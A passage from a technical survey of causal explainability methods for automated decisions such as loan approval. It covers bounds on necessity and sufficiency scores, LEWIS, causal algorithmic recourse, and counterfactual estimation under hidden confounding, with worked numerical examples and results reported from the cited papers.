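| Combined | largest of *A*₁ − *A*₀, *A* − *A*₀ and *A*₁ − *A* | smallest of *A*₁, 1 − *A*₀, share good and approved + share poor and refused, and *A*₁ − *A*₀ + share good and refused + share poor and approved |

The first entry comes from supposing that every applicant had a poor history. Nothing changes for people who already had one, so any fall in the approval rate comes from people who had a good one. At least that share of applicants were approved but would have been refused with a poor history. If half of the applicants in the age example have a good history, *A* is 0.55, *A*₀ is 0.35 and the share who have a good history and are approved is 0.4. The necessity score is then at least (0.55 − 0.35) / 0.4 = 0.5, and at most 0.75.

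If hidden confounding is possible, records alone cannot rule out any value from 0 to 1 for the necessity and sufficiency scores. An experiment alone cannot either, because people who would have chosen the attribute for themselves may differ from those who would not. For the combined score, records give an upper limit but no lower limit above 0. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) starts from the width of that range to work out which experiments would narrow it most.

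Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how much the combination can add. Mr A took a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who were not, so the manufacturer argues that the drug is nearly harmless. Outside the experiment, half of patients chose the drug. Of these, 2 in every 1,000 died, compared with 28 in every 1,000 of those who avoided it.

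Combined with the experiment, these figures prove that the drug killed Mr A, even though they seem to favour the manufacturer even more. According to the experiment, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Half the population avoided the drug, and 28 in every 1,000 of them died, which is 14 in every 1,000 of the whole population. Those deaths account for all 14, so none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the necessity score is exactly 1. The usual reading of the experiment alone would have suggested 0.125.

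Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers, and a small change in them can alter the result greatly. If the experiment had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the range for necessity would be 0 to 1. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how much data is needed to estimate such ranges.

The same combination can test monotonicity. If a good history never hurts an applicant, the actual approval rate must lie between the rate if no one had a good history and the rate if everyone did. Suppose an experiment shows that the lender would approve 30 per cent of applicants if none had good histories and 60 per cent if all did. A good history then helps on average, but if the lender actually approves 65 per cent of the same population, it must hurt some applicants.

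### Narrowing the range

Data on other attributes can narrow a range without the assumption that nobody loses. In the age example, the necessity score could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. For the score to reach 0.75, more older people would have to owe their loans to a good history than the approval rates for their age allow. If we calculate the limits for each age group and combine them, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.67.

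*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) generalises this approach. An analyst needs only enough of the causal diagram to know that the attribute under study does not affect the extra ones. The data can come from separate tables, such as one of approvals by age and another of approvals by region, even if no table gives both. Xie and Li tested the method on 1,000 random sets of probabilities for each number of extra attributes. With one extra attribute, the average width of the range for the combined score fell from 0.214 to 0.162. With six, it fell from 0.397 to 0.317, but the best single attribute alone reduced it to 0.325, so combining the tables added little.

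They also used data on a *mediator*, a variable through which the attribute affects the decision. In a test with one confounder and one mediator, the average width of the range fell from 0.283 to 0.242 with data on the confounder alone and to 0.231 with data on both. Mediators make the optimisation harder, and Xie and Li warn that a solver may stop at a solution that is best only among nearby ones. The reported range would then be too narrow and might exclude the true score.

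*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a bachelor's thesis by Maringgele (2025), suggests that better algorithms cannot make up for missing data. He simulated 2,000 causal models with hidden confounding and gave each method 500 records per model and no experimental data. Tian and Pearl's range for the combined score covered 51.6 per cent of the scale on average, and two general-purpose programs gave the same ranges. The method with the narrowest ranges averaged 48.2 per cent, but its ranges missed the true score in 0.8 per cent of cases. Tian and Pearl's range is the narrowest that such records allow, so the narrower ones must depend on a further assumption or an incomplete search.

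Additional information about the causes helped more. In a second set of simulations, Maringgele added an *instrument*, a variable that affects the attribute and can affect the outcome only through it. A random invitation to a budgeting course would be an instrument for attending it. The narrowest ranges from a method that used the instrument covered 42.0 per cent of the scale, compared with 50.5 per cent for Tian and Pearl's formula, which does not use it. One program's ranges covered 43.2 per cent, but they missed the true score in 17 per cent of the cases where it gave an answer.

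An assumption weaker than monotonicity can also narrow the range. The estimators in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) require either monotonicity or a conditional independence assumption, both of which may fail in practice. As one option, the paper suggests assuming that a person's two possible outcomes are positively correlated. In the example without confounding, this means that applicants whom the lender would approve with a good history are also more likely than others to be approved with a poor one. At least 24 per cent (0.8 × 0.3) would then get a loan either way, so at most 56 per cent would get one only with a good history. The combined score would be between 0.5 and 0.56 instead of 0.5 and 0.7.

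### From scores to advice

LEWIS also uses sufficiency scores for recourse. The user lists the attributes that an applicant can change, the effort each change takes and a success threshold, such as 0.9. LEWIS then looks for the lowest-effort set of changes whose sufficiency score reaches the threshold.

Galhotra and colleagues write this search as an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Each possible new value of each changeable attribute has a switch that is either 0 or 1, and at most one switch per attribute can be on. The programme minimises the total cost, subject to the condition that

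approval rate after the changes ≥ current approval rate + threshold × current refusal rate.

The rates here are for people who share the applicant's current values and the attributes that the changes would not affect. In the example without confounding, a threshold of 0.9 requires an approval rate of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 93 per cent, for an applicant with a poor history. A good history would raise the rate to only 80 per cent, so LEWIS would have to recommend another change as well. With a threshold of 0.7, the required rate would be 79 per cent, so a good history would be enough.

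To solve the programme quickly, they assume that each change adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of approval, whatever the applicant's other attributes. This is an assumption about the form of the equations, although they describe their general approach as making none. It fails for a model in which savings raise the odds of approval only for people with steady jobs.

A sufficiency score also describes what would have happened in the past, but an applicant wants to know what will happen if she acts now. The two are the same only if her background factors stay constant. Tian and Pearl consider this assumption reasonable for a patient's genes or a machine's parts, but less so in economic systems, where circumstances change quickly. An applicant who spends a year improving her credit history may lose her job in the meantime.

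### What the scores looked like on real data

Galhotra and colleagues applied LEWIS to four public datasets: German credit records, American census records with income as the outcome, a survey of drug use, and records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. They took the causal diagrams for the first two from an earlier paper on fairness, and the diagram for the offender records came from another paper. For the drug survey, they used a simple diagram in which country, age, gender and ethnicity affect all the other attributes, and all the attributes affect drug use. They did not test whether any of the diagrams was correct.

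In the German data, credit history and the state of the applicant's current account had sufficiency scores close to 1 but low necessity scores. Galhotra and colleagues find this plausible, since good borrowers usually have several things in their favour and losing one rarely overturns an approval. In the census data, age had a high necessity score and a low sufficiency score. They link this to a known flaw in the records, which give household income for married people. Growing older makes someone more likely to be married but does not guarantee it.

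The offender records came with scores from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Part of this analysis applied LEWIS to the output of COMPAS itself. LEWIS gave the number of previous crimes the highest global scores. Having more previous crimes was also more likely to worsen the predictions for Black offenders than for white ones.

Galhotra and colleagues then compared LEWIS with two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP is based on Shapley values. Neither gives a probability that a decision would have been different, so the researchers compared only how the methods ranked attributes. They had no correct ranking to check against, so they judged the rankings by how well they matched earlier research and common sense.

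Their treatment of age in the census data shows how flexible that standard is. They attribute SHAP's high ranking of age across the whole dataset to a mere correlation of age with marriage and better jobs, but they attribute LEWIS's high ranking of age for one person with a high income to the causal effect of age on marriage and occupation. Both explanations may be right, but the rankings alone cannot confirm them.

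The COMPAS comparison is better evidence because the program's scores are known to depend on criminal history and signs of juvenile delinquency. LEWIS ranked juvenile crime above age, while SHAP and another standard method ranked age higher.

### Tests with known answers

For a firmer test, Galhotra and colleagues used their own equations to generate 10,000 artificial credit records with six attributes each, then trained a model to predict a credit score from them. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate the true necessity and sufficiency scores by abduction, action and prediction.

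LEWIS's global scores were close to the true ones, and their spread shrank as the number of records grew. SHAP gave age and sex scores near zero, because these attributes affected the prediction only through savings and the state of the account. These scores are reasonable if the question is which inputs the model uses, and mistaken only if it is how age and sex matter in the applicant's life. LEWIS was given the correct diagram, so the test shows that its formulas work when the assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

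In another experiment, Galhotra and colleagues dropped the monotonicity assumption by changing the equations so that a higher age sometimes led to a worse prediction. They measured the violation as the probability that someone approved with the lower value would have been refused with the higher one. When this probability was below 0.25, LEWIS's scores were within 5 per cent of the true ones and ranked the attributes correctly.

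That result does not hold for every lender. In the credit history example without confounding, the lender approves 30 per cent of people with a poor history. If a quarter of those approved would have been refused with a good history, *d* is 0.075. The true necessity and sufficiency scores are then 0.72 and 0.82, but LEWIS would report 0.625 and 0.714. The error in the combined score is the violation multiplied by the approval rate at the lower value, so a violation of 0.25 matters little only when the lender approves few people with that value.

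On the artificial data, LEWIS's recourse calculation always found, for 1,000 people with unfavourable predictions, the easiest changes that achieved a true sufficiency score above 0.9. Computing time is also not much of an obstacle for LEWIS. When Galhotra and colleagues used a diagram with 100 variables and raised the number that a person could change from 5 to 100, the running time rose only from 1.65 to 8.35 seconds. On the real data, global scores took 0.75 seconds for the 1,000 German records and 7.5 seconds for the 48,000 census records.

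### Local scores

The tests with known answers covered global scores and recourse, but not local scores, which an individual applicant would receive. For a local score, Galhotra and colleagues hold all the person's other attributes fixed. But their proof of the bounds requires that the attribute under study not affect those held fixed. Income affects savings, so a local score for income violates this condition.

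The formula can give the wrong score, as it does for the applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 5. To find her sufficiency score for an income of 30, it uses the lender's decisions on people with an income of 30 and savings of 5. Their total is 40, and the lender refuses them all, so the formula gives a score of 0. But if she had earned 30, her savings would have been 8 and her total 46, and the lender would have approved her, so the correct score is 1. The error arises because the formula holds her savings fixed, as a nearest counterfactual explanation does.

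If LEWIS leaves savings out of the context, the score is two thirds. This is correct for refused applicants with an income of 20 as a group, but it ignores what can be inferred about this applicant from her savings. The recourse calculation leaves savings out because it uses only attributes that the recommended changes do not affect. The same applicant could therefore learn from LEWIS that a higher income would not have helped her and that raising her income has a two-thirds probability of success.

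If every input except one is fixed and the last is set to a stated value, most models can give only one decision, so the formula for a local score should give 0 or 1. Maeve's score is 28 per cent, probably because LEWIS estimates probabilities by fitting a regression to the model's decisions on test cases. No two applicants in the German data are likely to match on all 20 attributes, so her estimate has to be based on people who are only similar to her.

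*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes LEWIS as a method for populations and subgroups. This description fits the evidence better than the claim that LEWIS explains individual decisions. The paper's own method gives a value for the individual case but requires a fully specified causal model.

### When there is no diagram

Without a diagram, LEWIS assumes monotonicity and no confounding, and calculates the scores directly from the approval rates. In the age example, this would give a global necessity score of 0.625 instead of the correct 0.5. Wrongly assuming monotonicity can only make a score too low, but ignoring a common cause can also make it too high.

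Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that without a diagram, the scores measure correlations between an attribute and the decision among similar people, which have a causal meaning only if both assumptions hold. They argue that every method in explainable AI relies on causal assumptions, whether stated or not. LIME and SHAP, for example, assume that altering an input in the data imitates a real change. Galhotra and colleagues argue that LEWIS's assumptions are, at worst, much like those of existing methods, and that in better cases LEWIS replaces unrealistic assumptions with a diagram that people can inspect, check against data and correct. They add that the diagram need not be perfect to be useful.

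The reply is a good defence of LEWIS against LIME and SHAP, but it is less convincing for the explanations LEWIS gives applicants. SHAP gives an attribute a share of the credit for a prediction, which few people would read as a forecast. LEWIS gives the probability that the lender would have decided differently, so the same hidden assumption leads to a more specific false claim.

A developer could reduce this risk by reporting ranges. A range of 62.5 to 87.5 per cent would show an approved applicant how much the single figure depends on assuming monotonicity. But this range is still valid only if there is no confounding. Without that assumption or an experiment, the records would be consistent with any necessity score from 0 to 100 per cent.

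## One person's counterfactual when the equations are unknown

The applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 5 wants an answer about herself, but LEWIS's scores describe groups. Suppose her lender has a correct causal diagram and plenty of records, but does not know the savings equation. The lender cannot guarantee that an income of 29.375 would have been enough, because several equations fit the same records and give her different savings at that income. Researchers have tried assuming more about the equation, averaging over many equations, answering for similar people, and reporting a range.

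### Assuming a form for the equation

A common assumption is *additive noise*, which means that each variable equals some function of its direct causes plus a background factor. The function can be a curve of any shape. For savings,

savings = *f*(income) + background factor, so background factor = savings − *f*(income).

The second equation makes the assumption useful. A developer fits a curve to the records, and each person's background factor is their distance above or below the curve. The applicant's factor is −1, as before.

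The assumption is stronger than it looks. It means that someone who saves 1 less than the curve at an income of 20 would also save exactly 1 less at an income of 200. It may be more realistic for thrift to work in proportion to income:

savings = 0.3 × income × background factor.

The applicant's background factor is now 5 ÷ (0.3 × 20), or 5/6, and her savings at an income of *x* would be 0.25*x*. The lender's total becomes 1.5*x*, which reaches 45 when *x* is 30. If she had followed the earlier advice and reached an income of 29.375, her total would have been about 44.1 and the lender would have refused her again.

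A developer can use records to tell these two equations apart. If the background factor is independent of income, the additive equation gives savings the same spread at every income, while the multiplicative equation makes the spread twice as wide at an income of 40 as at 20. Von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, point out that additive noise does not allow such a change in spread. A developer who notices the change can take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, and proceed as before.

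But an equation can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose the background factor measures how much a person's relatives share money. Below an income of 25, people with generous relatives receive help and save more. Above 25, they are the ones who give help, so they save less:

- below 25, savings = 0.3 × income + background factor;
- from 25 upwards, savings = 0.3 × income − background factor.

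If the background factor is spread symmetrically around zero, the records look the same as they would under additive noise. But the applicant, whose background factor is −1, would have saved 1 *more* than the line at a higher income, so an income of 26.875 would have been enough. Another applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 7 would have needed 29.375, although the additive equation gives 26.875. Even an experiment that assigned incomes at random could not reveal the error. Records of the same people before and after pay rises would provide some evidence, as long as their background factors stayed the same.

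### Averaging over many equations

Even when additive noise holds, a fitted curve is only an estimate. Karimi and colleagues therefore average over many possible curves using a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. Fitting the process to the records makes curves that pass close to the data more probable. Each curve gives the applicant a different background factor and different savings at a new income. Karimi and colleagues also assume that the background factors follow a normal distribution, which gives a formula for the distribution of her savings.

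Suppose the records leave it equally probable that people save 20, 30 or 40 per cent of any extra income. The applicant would then have needed an income of 30.71, 29.375 or 28.33 respectively. An income of 29.375 would have been enough if the rate is 30 or 40 per cent, so it would have given her a two-thirds probability of getting the loan.

The method looks for the action that takes the least effort and satisfies

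average output of the lender's model ≥ 0.5 + margin × standard deviation of that output.

Here the output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. With no margin, 29.375 is enough, because the average is two thirds. With a margin of 2, 29.375 is not enough, because the standard deviation is 0.47. The method would then recommend 30.71, at which all three lines lead to approval. By choosing the margin, the developer decides how much extra effort to ask of applicants to lower the risk of failure.

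### Asking about similar people

A second method from Karimi and colleagues makes no assumption about the form of the equations. Like LEWIS's recourse programme, it estimates the average effect of an action among people who share the applicant's values for every attribute the action would not change. For a pay rise, these attributes might be age and education, but not savings.

To estimate the effect, Karimi and colleagues train a neural network, a *conditional variational autoencoder*, to turn random numbers into realistic savings for any given income. They still need the diagram and must still assume there is no hidden confounding.

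This answers a question on the middle level of Pearl's hierarchy, about what would happen to people like her rather than what would have happened to her. Suppose, as in the auditor's example, that the background factor is −4, −1, 2 or 8 equally often at every income. If everyone in her group had an income of 25.625, the lender would approve half of them, and the average output would be 0.5. But the lender would refuse her at that income, because she saves less than most of the group. With a margin of 2, the method would recommend an income of 33.125, which gets everyone in the group a loan but is 3.75 more than she needs.

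The group question is sometimes the right one, because a person's circumstances may change before she applies again. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues note in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) that recourse methods commonly assume they won't. If the background factor stands for lasting traits such as thrift, her own past is a good guide. If it stands for this year's rent and heating bills, it may be different by her next application, and the average over similar people may be a better forecast. Both methods treat each variable separately, so a developer can use one for savings and the other for a different variable. Explaining a past decision, however, requires the individual answer.

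### How often the advice worked

Karimi and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true equations. Three of the simulated systems had three variables each. A fourth imitated German credit records, with age, gender, education, loan amount, loan duration, income and savings as variables. They paired this one with three kinds of lending model. For each method, they calculated how often its advice would really have changed the decision and how much effort the advice required, as a percentage of each attribute's range. The table shows the success rate, with the effort in brackets.

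| Method | Linear equations | Curved, additive noise | Noise not additive | Loans, logistic model | Loans, neural network | Loans, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (10.9) | 100% (20.1) | 100% (13.2) | 100% (15.8) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (15.2) |
| One fitted line | 100% (11.0) | 54% (20.6) | 98% (14.0) | 19% (15.4) | 80% (11.0) | 94% (15.6) |
| One fitted curve | 90% (10.7) | 91% (20.6) | 70% (13.2) | 41% (15.6) | 87% (11.1) | 92% (15.1) |
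| Gaussian process | 100% (12.2) | 100% (21.9) | 95% (13.4) | 100% (18.0) | 100% (11.7) | 100% (16.3) |
| Similar people, neural network | 89% (12.1) | 98% (26.0) | 100% (13.6) | 94% (23.7) | 95% (12.0) | 100% (17.9) |
| Similar people, true equations | 90% (11.9) | 97% (26.3) | 100% (13.5) | 93% (22.0) | 95% (12.0) | 98% (17.0) |

The fitted line failed most strikingly with the logistic lending model, where its advice worked for only 19 per cent of people. That advice required an average effort of 15.4, nearly as much as the 15.8 for the correct advice. A search for the least effort aims to put everyone just over the lender's threshold, so a small error in the equation can leave most of them just short of it. The Gaussian process avoided this by recommending more effort, 18.0 on average.

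The last row shows why the group method sometimes fails. Even with the true equations, its advice worked for only 90 per cent of people in the linear system, so the failures there come from predicting effects for a group instead of one person, rather than from poor estimates. Its advice also tended to require more effort, because it has to work for the whole group.

Where the noise was not additive, the group method did best. It succeeded in all 100 runs, compared with 98 of 100 for the fitted line and 95 of 100 for the Gaussian process. The assumptions behind the line and the Gaussian process were both wrong there, yet both usually succeeded. A wrong form does not always lead to wrong advice, but a developer could not tell from the records which situation they were in.

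Karimi and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, which treated the neural network's random numbers as if they were background factors and inferred the applicant's own number from her savings. They call the results "pseudo-counterfactuals", because nothing guarantees that the network's numbers correspond to anything in her life. The advice still worked in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. All the methods had the correct diagram and data without hidden confounding, so these success rates are probably higher than a real lender could expect.

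### A range when causes are hidden

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption about the form of the equations and the assumption of no hidden confounding. But their method requires every variable to have a limited number of possible values, and it gives a range as its answer. The developer still needs a diagram of how the recorded variables affect one another.

The method works because only a few functions can connect variables that take few values. If income and savings are each either high or low, there are only four kinds of people, as in the credit history example. The background factor could be anything, but it matters only because it determines a person's kind. The developer can therefore replace it with the unknown shares of the four kinds at each income level. Linear programming then gives the range, as it does for Tian and Pearl's scores.

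Suppose the lender's model gives each application a score from 0 to 1 and approves those that score at least 0.5. An applicant with a high income scores 0.9 if her savings are high and 0.4 if they are low. Another applicant has a low income and low savings. She is either someone whose savings would be low at any income or someone whose savings would be high if her income were high.

If a hidden cause can link income and savings in any way, the lender can't tell from the records what her savings would be if her income were high. Her expected score with a high income could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, so the lender can't promise that a high income would get her the loan. If the score with a high income and low savings were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the range would be 0.6 to 0.9, and a high income would get her the loan whatever happened to her savings.

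Ruling out hidden confounding narrows the range. If 80 per cent of people with high incomes have high savings, compared with 30 per cent of those with low incomes, the probability that she would have had high savings is between 0.714 and 1, by the same arithmetic as the sufficiency score in the credit history example. Her expected score is therefore between 0.76 and 0.9.

Real cases may lie between these extremes, with hidden causes for some pairs of variables and not for others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues formulate this case, but the unknowns are multiplied together, so linear programming no longer works and a solver may miss the true minimum. They leave open how best to solve it.

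They give no figures for the width of the ranges. In preliminary experiments, they found that some combinations of lending model, data and applicant had an action whose lowest expected score was above 0.5, and that knowing which pairs were free of confounding usually narrowed the range. This is weak evidence that the method would often be useful.

A lowest expected score above 0.5 also doesn't guarantee approval. If an applicant would score 0.9 with probability 0.3 and 0.4 with probability 0.7, her expected score is 0.55, but the lender would probably refuse her. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest a stricter version that uses the worst possible score instead of the average.

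The method is also practical only for a few variables with a few values each, because the number of possible functions grows so quickly. With income and savings in five bands each, there are 5⁵, or 3,125, possible functions from income to savings. If age also affects savings and has five bands, there are 5²⁵, or about 300 quadrillion.

### Keeping a person's rank

A developer does not have to choose between the additive and multiplicative savings equations. In both, a person with a higher background factor has higher savings at any given income. Someone at the 40th percentile of savings among people who earn 20 would therefore be at the 40th percentile among people who earn 30 if they earned 30 instead. The developer can look up both percentiles in the records without writing down an equation.

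This works if savings vary continuously, the background factor is independent of income, and a higher factor always means higher savings. The last condition, *rank preservation*, concerns the background factor, whereas the monotonicity that LEWIS assumes concerns the attribute itself. Rank preservation fails in the example of the generous relatives, where the people who save most at low incomes save least at high ones. The equations in that example are still *invertible*, meaning that anyone who knows them can work out each person's background factor from their income and savings, so invertibility alone is not enough. Users cannot check rank preservation, the most important condition, because the records can look the same whether or not it holds.

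The problem is harder when the outcome is several numbers, such as savings and debts, because there is no obvious way to rank people on both at once. According to *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025), earlier work by Nasr-Esfahany and others (2023) left this case unsolved when there is no hidden confounding. If each person's two background factors are plotted as a point in a round cloud, the cloud looks the same after any rotation. Two models can therefore differ in how much they rotate the cloud at each income, fit the same records perfectly, and still disagree about what any one person's savings and debts would have been.

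De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose using *optimal transport*, which moves one distribution onto another with the smallest total squared distance. Under certain conditions on the distributions, only one map does this, and it generalises rank to several dimensions. In the *dynamic* version, the points move gradually along a flow, which a neural network can learn. Running the flow backwards from a person's actual outcome gives the background factors, and running it forwards from those factors with a changed cause gives the counterfactual.

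The method finds the right counterfactual only if the real process also links background factors to outcomes by such a map. There is no particular reason to expect household finances to follow the shortest route, and records cannot show whether they do, because the rotated models fit equally well. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report that when there is hidden confounding, invertibility alone can suffice if a recorded variable accounts for the confounding and affects the background factors strongly enough. A user can't observe the background factors, so this condition is hard to check too.

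The method was tested on ellipses, for which the true answers were known. The two background factors set an ellipse's length and width, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is the position of the point at that angle. Given one point, the method has to work out where the points at all other angles would be. Without hidden confounding, its average error was 0.76 per cent, compared with 607 per cent for the method of Nasr-Esfahany and others. But a similar flow without optimal transport had an error of only 2.3 per cent, so most of the improvement did not come from optimal transport.

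De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also applied the method to chest X-rays, where nobody knows the true counterfactual. They checked, for instance, whether changing the sex in an image left other attributes recognisable. After that change, the accuracy measure of a program that identifies race changed by 0.6 points, compared with 11.4 for an earlier method. They warn that good results on such checks do not establish causal validity.

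### A predictor that needs no diagram

All these methods require a diagram, but the neural network that Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *CAFE* does not. They trained it on many simulated causal models. For each model, they generated a table of records, one person's actual values, an intervention, and the outcome that person would have had under that intervention with the same background factors. The network learned to predict that outcome from the other three. A user gives it a real table, a person's values and a new value for one attribute, and it returns a probability distribution for the outcome without further training.

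CAFE assumes additive noise, independent background factors and no hidden variables. Han and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, and some technical ones, the exact distribution of the data and a diagram that fits it uniquely determine a person's counterfactual. Any uncertainty that remains with unlimited data then comes from not knowing which diagram is right.

They illustrate this with three variables, each pair of which has a correlation of ½. Six linear models fit the data, one for each order in which the variables could affect one another. Suppose we want to know how someone's third variable would have changed if their first had been 1 higher. In three of the models, the third variable comes before the first, so it would not have changed. In two, it would have risen by ½, and in one by ⅓. The correct answer is therefore "no change" with probability one half, a rise of ½ with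 probability one third and a rise of ⅓ with probability one sixth. CAFE's error in estimating the mean of this distribution fell from 0.46 with 50 records to 0.09 with 1,000.

Han and colleagues chose to treat the six orders as equally likely when they designed the simulations, and those probabilities depend on that choice. More data would not change them. An applicant whose explanation came from CAFE could reasonably ask why the model gave any weight to a diagram in which her savings determine her income.

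CAFE had a lower error than seven rival methods on six of seven public synthetic datasets where the data determine the answer in principle. Its error was still large on one dataset, at 1.20, compared with 1.37 for assuming that the outcome would have stayed the same. An estimate from 2,000 records can therefore be poor even when the question is identifiable.

Han and colleagues also tested CAFE in settings that break their assumptions. In one, a simulated production line with 104 hidden variables, the task was to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. At the lower of two forces, CAFE was right for 98 per cent of parts, while assuming no change was right for 93 or 94 per cent. At the higher force, CAFE was right for every part, but so was one of its rivals, which suggests that this version of the task was easy. In a simulation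 based on vineyard experiments, CAFE predicted how much sugar grapes would have contained if they had been harvested at a different time. Its average error was 2 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for assuming no change.

These results are encouraging, but both settings were simulations. Success in a factory model with hidden variables does not show that CAFE can handle the hidden variables in a bank's records. A user can partly check for additive noise by fitting a curve and seeing whether the leftover variation depends on the causes. The data in the example of the generous relatives would pass that check. No comparable check on the recorded data can rule out hidden variables in general.

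### Improving the outcome or only the prediction

A lender refuses an applicant because it predicts she won't repay. Suppose she borrows 7.5 from her brother the day before she applies again. Her savings are now 12.5, the lender's total is 45, and it approves her. The advice to raise her savings to 12.5 was correct, but she is no more likely to repay the loan, and she now owes her brother money.

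*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the model's decision, from *improvement*, a change in the real outcome that the model tries to predict. In its example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid with a model that uses their symptoms. Cough drops may get an infected visitor admitted, but they don't cure the infection. Nearest counterfactual explanations and the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues are both designed only to achieve acceptance.

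König and colleagues add the real outcome to the causal model as a variable with its own causes and effects. They then look for the action that takes the least effort and gives a chosen probability of improving that outcome, so they recommend changing only its causes. One version estimates this probability for the individual and needs the full structural causal model. Because the person's true outcome before the action is unknown, it calculates the probability of improvement under each possible outcome and weights the results by how likely each outcome is. The other version estimates the probability for similar people and needs only a causal diagram and no hidden confounding.

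For the group version, a promise of improvement also leads to a promise of acceptance. If there is no hidden confounding and the changed cases resemble some in the training data, the best predictor stays accurate after people change the causes of the outcome. Its average score among them then equals their probability of improvement, which we can call *g*. Let *a* be the share whom the model accepts and *t* the score needed for acceptance. Accepted people score at most 1 and the rest at most *t*, so *g* ≤ *a* + (1 − *a*)*t*, and therefore

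*a* ≥ (*g* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*).

With a threshold of 0.5, a 95 per cent probability of improvement guarantees acceptance for at least 90 per cent of the group. The individual version needs a predictor that also uses the person's values from before the action.

König and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data. The table shows results for the individual versions of the two causal methods, with a target of 95 per cent. "Refitted models" are other models trained on the same data with similar accuracy. A bank might switch to one before the applicant returns.

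| Simulated system | Method | Outcome improved | Original model accepts | Refitted models accept | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs are causes | Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One input is an effect | Nearest counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
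| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

In the third system, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first two methods recommended that applicants add to their GitHub profiles, which did not make any of them better programmers. The third method recommended getting a degree or more experience. Its recommendations cost about a hundred times as much as those of causal recourse, although that ratio depends on the costs König and colleagues assigned to each action.

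Causal recourse improved the outcome for only about half of people, even when every input was a cause of that outcome. This is because it is designed to bring a person's score just above 0.5, and in that system a score of 0.5 means a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome.

König and colleagues conclude that refitted models are unlikely to accept people who follow advice aimed only at acceptance, but their figures are less severe. In these three systems, refitted models still accepted 60 to 76 per cent of those people, and in a fourth, based on Covid screening, they accepted almost all of them. An applicant who cares only about getting the loan might reasonably prefer this advice, which takes less effort to follow.

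The lender has a stronger reason to avoid recommending actions that mislead its model. König and colleagues argue that a lender commits itself to wrong decisions if it guarantees loans for actions that don't improve repayment, and that if it guarantees nothing, applicants may make the effort and still be refused because the model has changed. König and colleagues accept that misleading a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable.

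This approach needs more causal knowledge than any other in this section, because the developer has to know what causes repayment as well as how the applicant's attributes affect one another. It also does little for someone who wants to contest a decision. If a screening model turned a visitor away because of her country of origin, following advice to get vaccinated might lower her real risk, but she would not learn from the advice that she would have been admitted if she came from a different country.

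## Images, graphs and text

A lending model takes in income and savings, which are also what applicants ask about. An image classifier takes in pixels, but people ask about someone's age, their hair colour or fluid around a lung, rather than what would have happened if one pixel had been darker. Models that take in text or molecules raise the same difficulty, because their inputs are individual words or chemical bonds.

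Suppose a program sorts photographs of faces into "young" and "old", and a woman it classed as young asks whether it would have classed her as old if she had been old. To answer, a system needs a list of concepts and a way to find their values in the photograph. It needs a causal model of how those concepts affect one another, which would show, for example, that ageing turns hair grey but dyeing hair grey doesn't change a person's age. It also needs a generator that can produce the photograph as it would have been, changing the concept and its effects but leaving everything else, such as the background, the same.

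*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts in one calculation, which produces statements of the same form as LEWIS's.

1. Find the values of the concepts in the photograph, and hold everything else in it fixed.
2. Change one concept in the causal model. Using what the actual values reveal about the background factors, work out how probable each combination of the affected concepts would have been.
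3. Generate a photograph for each combination and run the classifier on it.
4. Add up the probabilities of the combinations for which the classifier gives the foil.

This adds two assumptions to those of the causal model. First, anything in the photograph that is not on the list of concepts must be independent of the listed concepts. If jewellery is not listed, for instance, it must be unrelated to age or sex. Second, the list must include the concepts that could change the classifier's decision. Bjøru and colleagues warn developers not to list only the concepts that ought to matter, because the explanations could then miss an unexpected bias.

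### Faces without a causal model

An earlier system, described in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022), had the concepts and the generator but no model of how the concepts affect one another. It computed necessity and sufficiency scores for a program that labels faces as attractive or unattractive. It used StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. Similar lists give similar faces, so a small change to the numbers can make a face look younger or balder.

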